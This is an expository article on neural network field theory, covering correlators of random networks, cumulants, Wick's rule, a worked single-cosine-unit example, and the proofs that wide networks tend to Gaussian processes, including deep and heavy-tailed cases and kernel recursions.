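# Neural network field theory: correlators from random networks and the meaning of non-Gaussianity

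## Background: random networks, correlators and Gaussian fields

Neural network field theory treats a neural network with random parameters as a random field like those physicists study, and applies the same tools to both. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, a computer sets them at random, so an untrained network is a function picked by chance. A field is also a function, with a value at every point of space, just as temperature has a value at every point in a room. A field theory assigns probabilities to the possible functions. In *Neural Network Field Theories*, Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023) trace the connection to Radford Neal's doctoral thesis of the 1990s. Neal showed that a random network with one very wide layer behaves, under suitable assumptions, like the simplest kind of random field. Since then, some researchers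 have used field theory to understand networks, and others have built networks to get theories for physics.

### Random functions from random parameters

A standard small network has one hidden layer. It takes an input $x$, which may be a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(b_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

Each term in the sum is a unit. Unit $i$ multiplies the input by its weights $b_i$, adds an offset $c_i$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ and multiplies the result by a weight $a_i$. The number of units $N$ is the width. The architecture is the formula with its parameters left unspecified, and $\theta$ denotes all of those parameters. A probability density $P(\theta)$ specifies how likely different parameter values are. For an untrained network, $P(\theta)$ is the distribution used by the initialisation code, which very often draws each parameter independently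 from a Gaussian.

The smallest interesting case is a single cosine unit, $\phi(x) = a\cos(bx + c)$, with randomly drawn parameters. If the draw gives $a = 0.8$, $b = 1.5$ and $c = 0.3$, the network outputs 0.76 at $x = 0$ and −0.18 at $x = 1$. A second draw, $a = -1.2$, $b = -0.4$ and $c = 2.0$, gives a different wave, with outputs 0.50 and 0.04 at the same inputs. Each draw fixes the output at every $x$, so the only randomness is in which wave is drawn.

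The output of one untrained network means little by itself, because there is no reason to prefer one random draw of the parameters over another. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, therefore concludes that we should study the ensemble, meaning all the networks that one architecture and one parameter density can produce, each with its probability. Training changes the parameters, so after a time $t$ the ensemble has a new density $P_t(\theta)$, but in principle it can be studied in the same way.

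### Correlators

The basic measurements on an ensemble are averages of products of outputs. The $n$-point correlator, or $n$-point function, is

$$G^{(n)}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j=1}^{n}\phi(x_j)\Big] = \int\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\phi_\theta(x_j)\Big)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws. The one-point function is the mean output. The two-point function measures whether the outputs at two inputs tend to go up and down together. In the two draws above, the product $\phi(0)\phi(1)$ is −0.14 and then 0.02, and $G^{(2)}(0,1)$ is what the average of such products settles to over very many draws. If the mean is zero, the two-point function is the covariance of the outputs, usually called the kernel and written $K(x,y)$.

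Sometimes one can do the integral exactly. When one can't, the definition doubles as a procedure: draw $M$ networks, evaluate each at the chosen inputs, multiply, and average,

$$G^{(n)}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{M}\phi_\alpha(x_1)\cdots\phi_\alpha(x_n).$$

The error in a correlator estimated from $M$ random networks shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, so each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many networks. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, estimated two-, four- and six-point functions this way, using 100 runs of 100,000 networks each. They used the spread between runs to set a noise level and treated any deviation from the theoretical prediction below that level as consistent with zero.

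A neural network field theory consists of an architecture $\phi_\theta$ and a density $P(\theta)$ over its parameters, with correlators computed by integrating over those parameters. Ferko and Mutchler (2026), in *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*, state this in terms of probability measures. The architecture pushes $P(\theta)$ forward to a distribution over functions, so the probability of a set of functions is the probability of drawing parameters that produce a function in that set. They use "neural network" for any family of random functions with parameters, including families that would not be trained in practice. Physicists ordinarily compute a correlator as a sum over fields, and Ferko, Halverson and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Effects in Neural Network Field Theory*, describe the programme as replacing this sum with one over network parameters.

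This is a thin definition, and Halverson defends it as such in his lectures. It requires only an ensemble of functions and a way to compute their correlators. Physicists may also want symmetries, locality or a quantum-mechanical interpretation, but Halverson argues that for each of these, some thriving community of physicists does without it. That seems right, but under this definition nearly any random function qualifies, including the single cosine, so calling a network a field theory is mostly a choice of vocabulary. The substantive claims are about which extra properties a particular architecture has. Even the existence of the desired field can be one of them. A network of fixed width always defines a distribution over functions, but in general this is only a regularised version of that field. *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) examines whether such distributions converge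 as the network grows.

### Moments and cumulants

Fix one input, so that $\phi$ is an ordinary random number. Its moments are $\mu_r = \mathbb{E}[\phi^r]$. Higher moments mix old information with new: a large $\mu_4$ may mean that the distribution has heavy tails, or only that its variance is large. Cumulants separate the two, and the cleanest route to them is a generating function. Assume that $\phi$ and $-\phi$ are equally likely, so the odd moments vanish, and define

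$$Z(J) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{J\phi}\right] = 1 + \frac{\mu_2}{2!}J^2 + \frac{\mu_4}{4!}J^4 + \cdots$$

The moments are the derivatives of $Z$ at $J = 0$. Now take the logarithm, $W(J) = \log Z(J)$, and expand it with $\log(1+u) = u - u^2/2 + \cdots$:

$$W(J) = \frac{\mu_2}{2!}J^2 + \frac{\mu_4 - 3\mu_2^2}{4!}J^4 + \cdots$$

The cumulant $\kappa_r$ is the $r$-th derivative of $W$ at zero. The second cumulant is the variance, and the fourth is $\kappa_4 = \mu_4 - 3\mu_2^2$, the fourth moment minus the part the variance accounts for. Dividing $\kappa_4$ by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, a dimensionless number that is positive when the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's.

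The logarithm also simplifies sums of independent random numbers. The $Z$ of such a sum is the product of the separate $Z$'s, so the $W$'s add, and so do all the cumulants. Moments generally don't add (the fourth moment of a sum contains a cross term in the two variances). Because cumulants add, it takes only a few lines to prove the central limit theorem, which explains why wide networks with independent units are Gaussian.

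For a whole function, the number $J$ becomes a function $J(x)$, which physicists call a source, and the generating function becomes

$$Z[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\int d^dx\,J(x)\phi(x)}\right], \qquad W[J] = \log Z[J].$$

Physicists call $Z[J]$ the partition function. Differentiating it with respect to the values of $J$ at $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and then setting $J$ to zero, returns $G^{(n)}$. The same operation on $W[J]$ returns the connected correlator $G_c^{(n)}$, which is the cumulant under its physics name. Write $K_{ij}$ for $K(x_i,x_j)$ and leave the four inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$ understood. When the odd correlators vanish, the four-point case is

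$$G_c^{(4)} = G^{(4)} - K_{12}K_{34} - K_{13}K_{24} - K_{14}K_{23}.$$

When all four points are equal, this reduces to $\mu_4 - 3\mu_2^2$. The condition on odd correlators is mild. It holds whenever the density of the output weights $a_i$ is symmetric about zero and independent of the other parameters, because flipping the sign of every $a_i$ then flips the sign of $\phi$ without changing the probability density.

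### Gaussian processes and Wick's rule

A random function is a Gaussian process if its outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The word "jointly" matters, since each output can follow a bell curve on its own while the outputs together do not follow a multivariate one. If the mean is zero, the kernel fixes everything else. Completing the square in the Gaussian integral gives

$$Z[J] = \exp\left(\frac{1}{2}\int d^dx\,d^dy\,J(x)K(x,y)J(y)\right).$$

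So $W[J]$ is exactly quadratic in $J$. A third derivative of a quadratic is zero, and therefore every connected correlator beyond two points vanishes.

The full correlators don't vanish, but they contain nothing new. Wick's rule gives them: list all the ways of splitting the $n$ points into pairs, write a factor of $K$ for each pair, and add up the results. Four points have 3 pairings, so in the same shorthand

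$$G^{(4)} = K_{12}K_{34} + K_{13}K_{24} + K_{14}K_{23}.$$

Six points have 15 pairings and eight have 105. An odd number of points cannot be fully paired, so the correlator is zero. The three products subtracted in the four-point formula are Wick's sum, so $G_c^{(4)}$ is the difference between the true four-point function and that of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. If $G_c^{(4)}$ is nonzero for any choice of points, the ensemble is not Gaussian. The ensemble can still be non-Gaussian if $G_c^{(4)}$ is zero everywhere, because the deviation may first appear at six or more points.

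### The action, and two descriptions of one ensemble

Physicists rarely define a field theory by a recipe for producing fields. They write down an action, a functional $S[\phi]$ that takes in a whole function and returns a number, and declare that the probability of a field is proportional to $e^{-S[\phi]}$. For a single Gaussian number with variance $K$, the action is $\phi^2/2K$. For a zero-mean Gaussian process it is

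$$S[\phi] = \frac{1}{2}\int d^dx\,d^dy\,\phi(x)\,K^{-1}(x,y)\,\phi(y),$$

where $K^{-1}$ is the inverse of $K$ in the sense in which matrices have inverses. (Demirtas and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in their introduction and restore it further on. It has to be there if $K$ is to be the covariance.)

A quadratic action like this defines a free theory. Adding a term such as $\phi^4$ breaks Wick's rule and makes the theory interacting. The names come from particle physics, where, as Halverson and colleagues explain, the pairings in Wick's rule correspond to particles that pass each other undisturbed, and non-quadratic terms make the particles affect one another. In a network ensemble, "interacting" means only that the outputs have some nonzero connected correlator beyond two points. It does not refer to links between the network's units.

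The same ensemble can thus have two descriptions, which Demirtas and colleagues call parameter space and function space. The parameter-space description starts from the architecture and $P(\theta)$. Sampling is then easy, because any machine-learning library can initialise networks quickly. Correlators are integrals over parameters, but the action is usually unknown. The function-space description starts from the action, which gives the relative probability of any two fields. Producing typical fields is hard, however, and people who simulate field theories on a lattice put a great deal of effort into Monte Carlo methods for doing so.

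Both descriptions are available for an infinitely wide network with independent units, because we can compute $K$ from the parameters and invert it to get the quadratic action. In other cases, we have to reconstruct an action from the correlators, typically as a series, and an ordinary action may not exist. The single cosine unit is an extreme example. Its ensemble contains only cosine waves, so a density on functions would have to vanish on every other function.

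Network field theories are usually Euclidean because, as *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024) explains, most networks take inputs in ordinary $n$-dimensional space. Squared distance there is a sum of squares, and no coordinate acts as time, which enters with the opposite sign in relativity. "Euclidean" in this sense doesn't imply that the statistics are the same in every place or direction, or that the theory is quantum. The randomness is classical, and an ensemble translates into a quantum theory only if its correlators meet further conditions, including reflection positivity.

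### One cosine unit, worked by hand

The cosine unit is simple enough to do completely. It is the building block of cos-net, the architecture that Halverson (2021), in *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons*, introduced. Take a one-dimensional input and

$$\phi(x) = a\cos(bx + c),$$

with $a$ Gaussian of mean zero and variance $\sigma_a^2$, $b$ Gaussian of mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $c$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, all independent. The trick in Halverson's 2021 paper is to average over the phase $c$ first.

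For the two-point function, write the product of cosines as a sum:

$$\cos(bx+c)\cos(by+c) = \frac{1}{2}\cos\left(b(x-y)\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cos\left(b(x+y)+2c\right).$$

The second term runs through whole periods as $c$ varies, so it averages to zero. The average of $\cos(bt)$ over the Gaussian $b$ is $e^{-\sigma_b^2t^2/2}$, and $a^2$ averages to $\sigma_a^2$. Hence

$$K(x,y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2}\,e^{-\sigma_b^2(x-y)^2/2}.$$

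The kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs. A Gaussian process with the same kernel exists, and measuring the two-point function cannot distinguish it from the cosine unit.

The four-point function can. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is $\mathbb{E}[a^4] = 3\sigma_a^4$. In the product of four cosines, the only terms that survive the average over $c$ are those in which two phases enter with a plus sign and two with a minus. There are three of them, each with coefficient 1/8, so

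$$G^{(4)} = \frac{3\sigma_a^4}{8}\left(e^{-\sigma_b^2(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)^2/2} + e^{-\sigma_b^2(x_1+x_3-x_2-x_4)^2/2} + e^{-\sigma_b^2(x_1+x_4-x_2-x_3)^2/2}\right).$$

Put all four points at the same place. The bracket equals 3 and $G^{(4)} = 9\sigma_a^4/8$. Wick's rule would give $3K^2 = 3\sigma_a^4/4$. The difference is the fourth cumulant,

$$\kappa_4 = \frac{9\sigma_a^4}{8} - \frac{6\sigma_a^4}{8} = \frac{3\sigma_a^4}{8},$$

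and dividing by the squared variance $\sigma_a^4/4$ gives an excess kurtosis of 3/2. The general cos-net formula in Demirtas and colleagues returns the same cumulant at width one. So a single unit, which has no other unit to be connected to, is an interacting theory.

The output $\phi(x)$ is not Gaussian, even though every parameter that carries a scale here is. For fixed $b$ and $c$, $\phi(x)$ is a constant times $a$, so it is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_a^2\cos^2(bx+c)$. But $b$ and $c$ change from draw to draw, so this variance ranges from zero to $\sigma_a^2$. Mixing Gaussians of different widths produces a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian of the same variance. Gaussian parameters guarantee Gaussian outputs when the architecture is linear in them, as it would be here if $a$ were the only random parameter.

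The effect isn't confined to a single point. Set $\sigma_a = \sigma_b = 1$ and put two of the four points at $x$ and the other two at $y$:

| Distance between x and y | K(x,y) | Four-point function | Wick's rule | Connected part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.125 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.801 | 0.434 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

At distance 3 the outputs are practically uncorrelated, but the connected part is larger than at distance zero, and it stays at 0.5 however far apart the points are. This happens because the outputs at all points share the same amplitude $a$. If a network draws a large $a$, its outputs vary widely everywhere, so a large output at $x$ makes a large output of either sign at $y$ more likely. This couldn't happen with jointly Gaussian outputs, because zero correlation would make them independent.

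The same unit shows that one vanishing cumulant is not enough to establish that an ensemble is Gaussian. At a single point with $\sigma_a = 1$, its moments are $\mu_2 = 0.5$, $\mu_4 = 1.125$ and $\mu_6 = 4.6875$. The sixth cumulant is $\mu_6 - 15\mu_4\mu_2 + 30\mu_2^3 = 4.6875 - 8.4375 + 3.75$, which is exactly zero even though the ensemble is clearly non-Gaussian.

Fourth cumulants are harder to estimate from samples than variances. With 100,000 draws of this unit, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 0.003 for a true value of 0.5, or 0.6%. The estimated fourth cumulant has a standard error of about 0.010 for a true value of 0.375, or nearly 3%. This error does not shrink in proportion to the cumulant, so an ensemble with a similar output scale but a tenth of the non-Gaussianity needs roughly a hundred times as many networks for the same relative precision.

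Whether non-Gaussianity is a problem depends on the target theory. *Spinning Conformal Correlators from Neural Networks* (2026) aims to construct the free electromagnetic field, whose correlators must obey Wick's rule. A single copy of its network has Gaussian parameters but a non-Gaussian output, much like the cosine unit. The paper therefore sums many independent copies, rescaled to keep the two-point function unchanged, and the sum becomes Gaussian as the number of copies goes to infinity.

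## 1994 to 2019: why wide networks with independent units are Gaussian

Research on wide random networks began in Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before seeing any data. For a neural network, the prior is a distribution over weights. *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1994) points out that such a prior has no obvious relation to anything we know. People may believe that a function is smooth or roughly periodic, but hardly anyone has beliefs about individual weights. Neal therefore asked which distribution over functions a given distribution over weights implies. For one hidden layer with independent Gaussian weights, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity.

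### The limit by cumulants

Write the output of a network with one hidden layer as

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(x), \qquad h_i(x) = a_i\,\sigma(b_i\cdot x + c_i),$$

so that $h_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$. Suppose for now that each $h_i$ has mean zero and finite moments. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ amounts to giving the output weights a variance proportional to $1/N$, which is also what most initialisation code does. The generating function of the whole network is then

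$$Z_\phi[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\int J h_i}\right] = \prod_{i=1}^{N} Z_{h_i}\!\left[\frac{J}{\sqrt N}\right] = \left(Z_h\!\left[\frac{J}{\sqrt N}\right]\right)^{N}.$$

Independence gives the middle equality and identical distribution the last one. Taking logarithms,

$$W_\phi[J] = N\,W_h\!\left[\frac{J}{\sqrt N}\right].$$

The term of order $r$ in $J$ picks up a factor $N$ from the front and $N^{-r/2}$ from the argument. The connected correlators of the network are therefore those of a single unit, divided by a power of the width:

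$$G_c^{(r)}(x_1,\dots,x_r) = \frac{G_{c,h}^{(r)}(x_1,\dots,x_r)}{N^{r/2-1}}.$$

At $r=2$ the power is zero, so the network has the same kernel as a single unit at every width. The connected four-point function falls as $1/N$ and the six-point function as $1/N^2$. As $N\to\infty$, only the connected two-point function remains, so $W_\phi$ is quadratic and the ensemble is a Gaussian process. Because $J$ is a function over all inputs, the argument covers every finite set of them, which gives joint Gaussianity. The excess kurtosis is 3/2 for the cosine unit above and 0.015 for a sum of 100 independent copies.

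Only division by $\sqrt N$ keeps the variance finite and nonzero as $N$ grows. Without any division the variance would grow in proportion to $N$, and dividing by $N$ would make the two-point function vanish along with the higher cumulants. At $r=1$ the formula gives a factor $\sqrt N$, so the units need mean zero to keep the output's mean from diverging.

### What each assumption does

A network of finite width $N$ keeps every cumulant that its units have, but the higher ones shrink as $N$ grows. The size of these higher cumulants became a research subject of its own from 2019.

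The Gaussian limit depends mainly on the units being independent. The $r$-th cumulant of a sum of $N$ terms is a sum of $N^r$ joint cumulants, one for each way of choosing $r$ units with repetition. A joint cumulant vanishes whenever the chosen units split into two independent groups, so for independent units the only terms left are the $N$ in which the same unit is chosen every time. With dependent units, many more terms can be nonzero, and a factor of $N^{-r/2}$ may no longer be enough to suppress them.

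Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* gives an early example of this failure. Bayesians often draw the variance of the output weights at random instead of fixing it, then draw all the weights with that variance. Every unit then depends on the same random number, so the central limit theorem no longer applies, and the output at infinite width is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Williams avoids the problem by holding the variance fixed while taking the limit and averaging over it afterwards.

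Independent units need not be identically distributed for $W_\phi$ to have a Gaussian limit, as long as no small group of them dominates the sum. The precise requirement, called the Lindeberg condition, is that the share of the total variance that comes from terms larger in size than any fixed fraction of the total standard deviation goes to zero as $N$ grows. Der and Lee's *Beyond Gaussian Processes* gives an example where this condition fails. The output weights are $v_j = \pm 2^{-j}$ with random signs, the hidden units output +1 or −1, and there is no further rescaling. The sum is then a random binary expansion, and at any input it is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

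A number that equals $\pm s$ with equal probability has variance $s^2$ and fourth cumulant $-2s^4$. Adding these over all units gives a variance of $1/3$ and a fourth cumulant of $-2/15$, so the excess kurtosis is −6/5, which matches a uniform distribution. The network has infinitely many independent units with finite variance, yet its output is not Gaussian, because the first unit alone contributes three quarters of the variance.

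Finite variance is a weaker condition than the cumulant argument used, since that argument needed every moment to be finite. One can do better with the characteristic function $\mathbb{E}[e^{it\phi}]$, which exists for any random number. If a unit has variance $v$ at some input, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{it\phi}\right] = \left(1 - \frac{t^2 v}{2N} + \cdots\right)^{N} \to e^{-t^2v/2},$$

and the higher moments never enter. This matters for field theory because it separates two kinds of convergence. Suppose the output weights follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The four-point function at a single input is then infinite at every finite width, even though the probability distribution of the output converges to a Gaussian. A theorem about convergence in distribution doesn't by itself imply that the correlators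 converge.

The formula for $\phi$ above omits a random offset that many networks add to the output after the sum over units. Nothing averages this offset, so if it is non-Gaussian, the output stays non-Gaussian at any width. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) therefore makes all offsets Gaussian and allows other distributions only for the weights.

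### Weights with infinite variance

Neal also considered output weights with infinite variance. Here the natural choice is a symmetric stable distribution, whose characteristic function is $e^{-s^\alpha|t|^\alpha}$ with a scale $s$ and an index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$ and the Cauchy distribution has $\alpha = 1$. Below $\alpha = 2$ the density falls only as $|v|^{-1-\alpha}$ for large $v$, too slowly for the variance to be finite. A weighted sum of independent stable numbers with the same index is again stable, which makes the limit easy to compute. Let the output weights $v_j$ be stable, write $g_j$ for the value of hidden unit $j$ at some input, and divide by $N^{1/\alpha}$ in place of $\sqrt N$:

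$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{it}{N^{1/\alpha}}\sum_{j=1}^N v_j g_j\right)\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-s^\alpha|t|^\alpha|g|^\alpha/N}\right]\right)^{N} \to \exp\left(-s^\alpha|t|^\alpha\,\mathbb{E}|g|^\alpha\right).$$

The output has a stable distribution with the same index as the weights. Neal established this for a single input but had only numerical evidence for the joint distribution over several inputs. Der and Lee proved the joint case and showed that it is enough for the weights to have the right power-law tails.

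The two kinds of limit differ in how much a single unit can contribute to the output. In a network with 10,000 standard Gaussian output weights, the largest weight is typically about 4, which becomes 0.04 after division by $\sqrt N = 100$, so no single unit matters. With Cauchy weights of scale 1, the divisor is $N$, but the largest weight also grows like $N$. Its median size after division is about 0.92 at any large width, so a few units remain visible in the output. In one of Der and Lee's examples, where the hidden units are step functions, Gaussian output weights produce a function that locally looks like Brownian motion, while Cauchy weights produce sudden jumps wherever a heavily weighted unit switches.

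Later papers extended these limits to deeper networks. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, proved that networks of any fixed depth with stable weights converge to stable processes when all layers widen together. *$\alpha$-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) allows some layers to have light-tailed weights and others heavy-tailed ones. Heavy-tailed initialisation is uncommon in practice, but *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) cites its use as a prior for reconstructing images with sharp edges, and notes evidence that training by gradient descent can itself produce heavy-tailed weights.

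A theory built on correlators is poorly suited to heavy-tailed networks. When $\alpha < 2$, the output has infinite variance, so there is no kernel and connected correlators are undefined. The ensemble is still a well-defined, non-Gaussian distribution over functions, but one has to study it through characteristic functions.

### Kernels for one hidden layer

Neal's theorem establishes that a limiting Gaussian process exists, but to use the process one needs its kernel. Williams computed it in closed form for two kinds of hidden unit. For units that apply the error function (an S-shaped curve much like tanh), write $\tilde x = (1, x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input with an extra 1 for the offset, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of a unit's incoming weights. Then

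$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)g(y)] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2\,\tilde x^T\Sigma\,\tilde y}{\sqrt{(1+2\,\tilde x^T\Sigma\,\tilde x)(1+2\,\tilde y^T\Sigma\,\tilde y)}}.$$

For inputs far from the origin this is close to $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so inputs in opposite directions give nearly opposite outputs. With such a formula, one can make Bayesian predictions from $n$ training examples by inverting an $n\times n$ matrix. Williams remarked that computing with an infinite network may therefore be easier than computing with a finite one. In small experiments with one input, a finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as the infinite one, though sometimes ten were enough.

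The ReLU unit, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, later became the standard choice. Its kernel is easy to work out in one input dimension. Start without offsets:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i x),$$

with standard Gaussian $a_i$ and $b_i$. If $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs, no unit is active at both, so $K(x,y) = 0$. If they have the same sign, half of the units are active on average and $K(x,y) = |xy|$. Every such network is just two straight rays meeting at the origin, however many units it has.

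Offsets make the functions more interesting. Replace $b_ix$ by $b_ix + c_i$ with $c_i$ also standard Gaussian. The inputs to a unit at $x$ and $y$ are then two correlated Gaussian numbers with variances $1+x^2$ and $1+y^2$ and correlation

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1+xy}{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+y^2)}}.$$

Put $(b_i,c_i)$ in polar coordinates, with radius $r$ and angle $\psi$ measured from the direction of $(x,1)$. The two inputs to the unit become $\sqrt{1+x^2}\,r\cos\psi$ and $\sqrt{1+y^2}\,r\cos(\psi-\theta)$, and both are positive for $\psi$ between $\theta - \pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The average of $r^2$ is 2, and the remaining integral over $\psi$ is elementary:

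$$K(x,y) = \frac{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+y^2)}}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\right).$$

This is a case of the arccosine kernel, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. It gives $K(0,0) = 1$, $K(1,1) = 2$, $K(0,1) = 1.068$ and $K(1,-1) = 0.637$. At $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, the inputs to a unit are uncorrelated, but the network's outputs have a correlation of 0.32. This is because a ReLU unit never returns a negative number, so the average product of its outputs at the two points is positive.

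### Deep networks

The simple argument fails with more than one hidden layer because all the units in the second hidden layer take their inputs from the same first layer. These units are therefore dependent, and the output is no longer a sum of independent terms. Neal had looked at deep networks numerically, but proofs appeared only in 2017 and 2018.

Let $z_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the input to unit $i$ of layer $\ell$, before the nonlinearity. The next layer receives

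$$z_i^{(\ell+1)}(x) = \beta_i + \sqrt{\frac{C_W}{N}}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\right),$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are independent with variance 1 and the offsets $\beta_i$ have variance $C_b$. Take Gaussian weights and hold layer $\ell$ fixed. The $z_i^{(\ell+1)}$ are then exactly Gaussian and independent of one another, with covariance

$$\hat K(x,y) = C_b + \frac{C_W}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\right)\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}(y)\right).$$

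The only random quantity that the units of layer $\ell+1$ share is $\hat K$, which varies across draws of the network. Because $\hat K$ is an average over $N$ units, it converges to its expected value as $N$ grows. In that limit the units no longer share anything random, so they are independent.

The expected value gives the kernel recursion:

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,y) = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)\right],$$

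where $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ and $K^{(\ell)}(y,y)$, and covariance $K^{(\ell)}(x,y)$. With Gaussian weights in the first layer, the recursion starts from $K^{(1)}(x,y) = C_b + C_W\,x\cdot y/d$. A network with $L$ hidden layers has the kernel $K^{(L+1)}$, and one computes it one layer at a time from three numbers per pair of inputs.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derived this by making the hidden layers infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first. Each layer then receives exactly Gaussian inputs from independent units, so the one-layer argument applies again. But in a real network, all layers have finite width at the same time. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, note that the recursion alone doesn't settle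 this case, because small departures from Gaussianity in one layer could in principle affect the limit in the next.

It remains to show that $\hat K$ still settles when the units it averages over are dependent. The variance of an average of $N$ similar terms is the variance of one term divided by $N$, plus roughly the covariance between two different terms. So it is enough that the covariance between two units goes to zero, and it does, since it comes entirely from fluctuations of the previous layer's average. For ReLU units with $C_W = 2$ and $C_b = 0$, the inputs to two units in the second hidden layer are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of $5/(2N+15)$, where $N$ is the width of the first hidden layer. That is 0.14 for ten units, 0.023 for a hundred and 0.0025 for a thousand. Hanin points out that Neal's thesis mistakenly treats several outputs of one network as independent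 because their incoming weights are, which is true only in the infinite-width limit.

The proofs differ in how much they assume. Matthews and colleagues let all layers widen at once, at any relative rates, but require Gaussian weights and a nonlinearity that grows at most linearly. Some limit on growth is necessary, because some nonlinearities turn a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy one, which would give the next layer infinite variance. Their theorem covers only countably many inputs, so it doesn't establish whether the limiting functions are continuous. Hanin proves convergence for continuous functions on any closed, bounded region, and allows any weight distribution with mean zero and finite moments and any nonlinearity with polynomial growth. In the limit, only the variance of the weights matters, except in the first layer, where each unit sums over a fixed number of inputs, so the other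 details of the weight distribution don't average out.

Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, extended the result from fully connected networks to most architectures then in use, including convolutional and recurrent networks, normalisation layers and, with suitable scaling, attention. Recurrent networks need a new argument because they apply the same weight matrix at every step. After one step, the values in the network depend on that matrix, so conditioning on them changes its distribution, and it no longer acts like a fresh random matrix. To handle this, Yang's proof writes a network as a short program of matrix multiplications and nonlinearities and tracks the covariances line by line. In one example, a recurrent network reads two sentences, of seven and nine words, and outputs a number after each word. At infinite width the 16 numbers are jointly Gaussian, and simulations at width 1,000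 matched the prediction.

Applying the recursion to the ReLU network above, with $C_W = 2$ and no offsets after the first layer, gives these correlations between the outputs at two inputs:

| Inputs | Before any hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.707 | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.000 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 |
| 3 and −3 | −0.800 | 0.027 | 0.332 | 0.502 |

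Each layer pushes the correlations towards 1. If one kept adding layers after taking the width to infinity, the outputs at all inputs would become perfectly correlated and the kernel would no longer distinguish the inputs. The theorems apply to a fixed depth as the width grows, so they don't cover networks whose depth and width grow together.

Finite networks can be close to the limit even at modest widths. Matthews and colleagues found that Bayesian predictions from networks with three hidden layers of 50 units closely agreed with those of the matching Gaussian process on five of six small datasets. On one of the five, the network computation took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. On the sixth, about the drag on yacht hulls, the predictions differed and the finite network did clearly better. Lee and colleagues found the opposite tendency on two standard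 image-classification tasks, where networks trained by gradient descent improved as they became wider and the Gaussian process typically did better still.

### The limit as a free theory

In physics terms, the infinitely wide network is a free field theory with the quadratic action $S[\phi] = \frac{1}{2}\int d^dx\,d^dy\,\phi(x)\,K^{-1}(x,y)\,\phi(y)$. Demirtas and colleagues call such theories generalised free theories because, unlike the free theories in physics textbooks, they need not be local. An action is local if it is a single integral over $x$ of a function of $\phi$ and finitely many of its derivatives at $x$. In the double integral above, $K^{-1}(x,y)$ couples the field at $x$ directly to the field at $y$, so the action is local only if $K^{-1}(x,y)$ vanishes whenever $x$ and $y$ differ.

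Three inputs, at 0, 1 and 2, are enough to show how special that is. For Gaussian outputs, the entry of the inverse $3\times3$ covariance matrix that links the two ends is zero exactly when the ends are independent given the middle value, which means their correlation equals the product of the two neighbour correlations. With the kernel $e^{-|x-y|}$, neighbours have correlation $e^{-1}$ and the ends have $e^{-2}$, so the entry is zero. With the cosine network's kernel, which is proportional to $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, neighbours have correlation $e^{-1/2}$. The product is $e^{-1}$, but the ends have correlation $e^{-2}$, so they still have a correlation of −0.37 given the middle value.

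When the kernel depends only on $x-y$, a Fourier transform gives the general rule. Write $\tilde K(p)$ for the transform of the kernel and $\tilde\phi(p)$ for that of the field. Then

$$S[\phi] = \frac{1}{2}\int\frac{d^dp}{(2\pi)^d}\,\frac{|\tilde\phi(p)|^2}{\tilde K(p)}.$$

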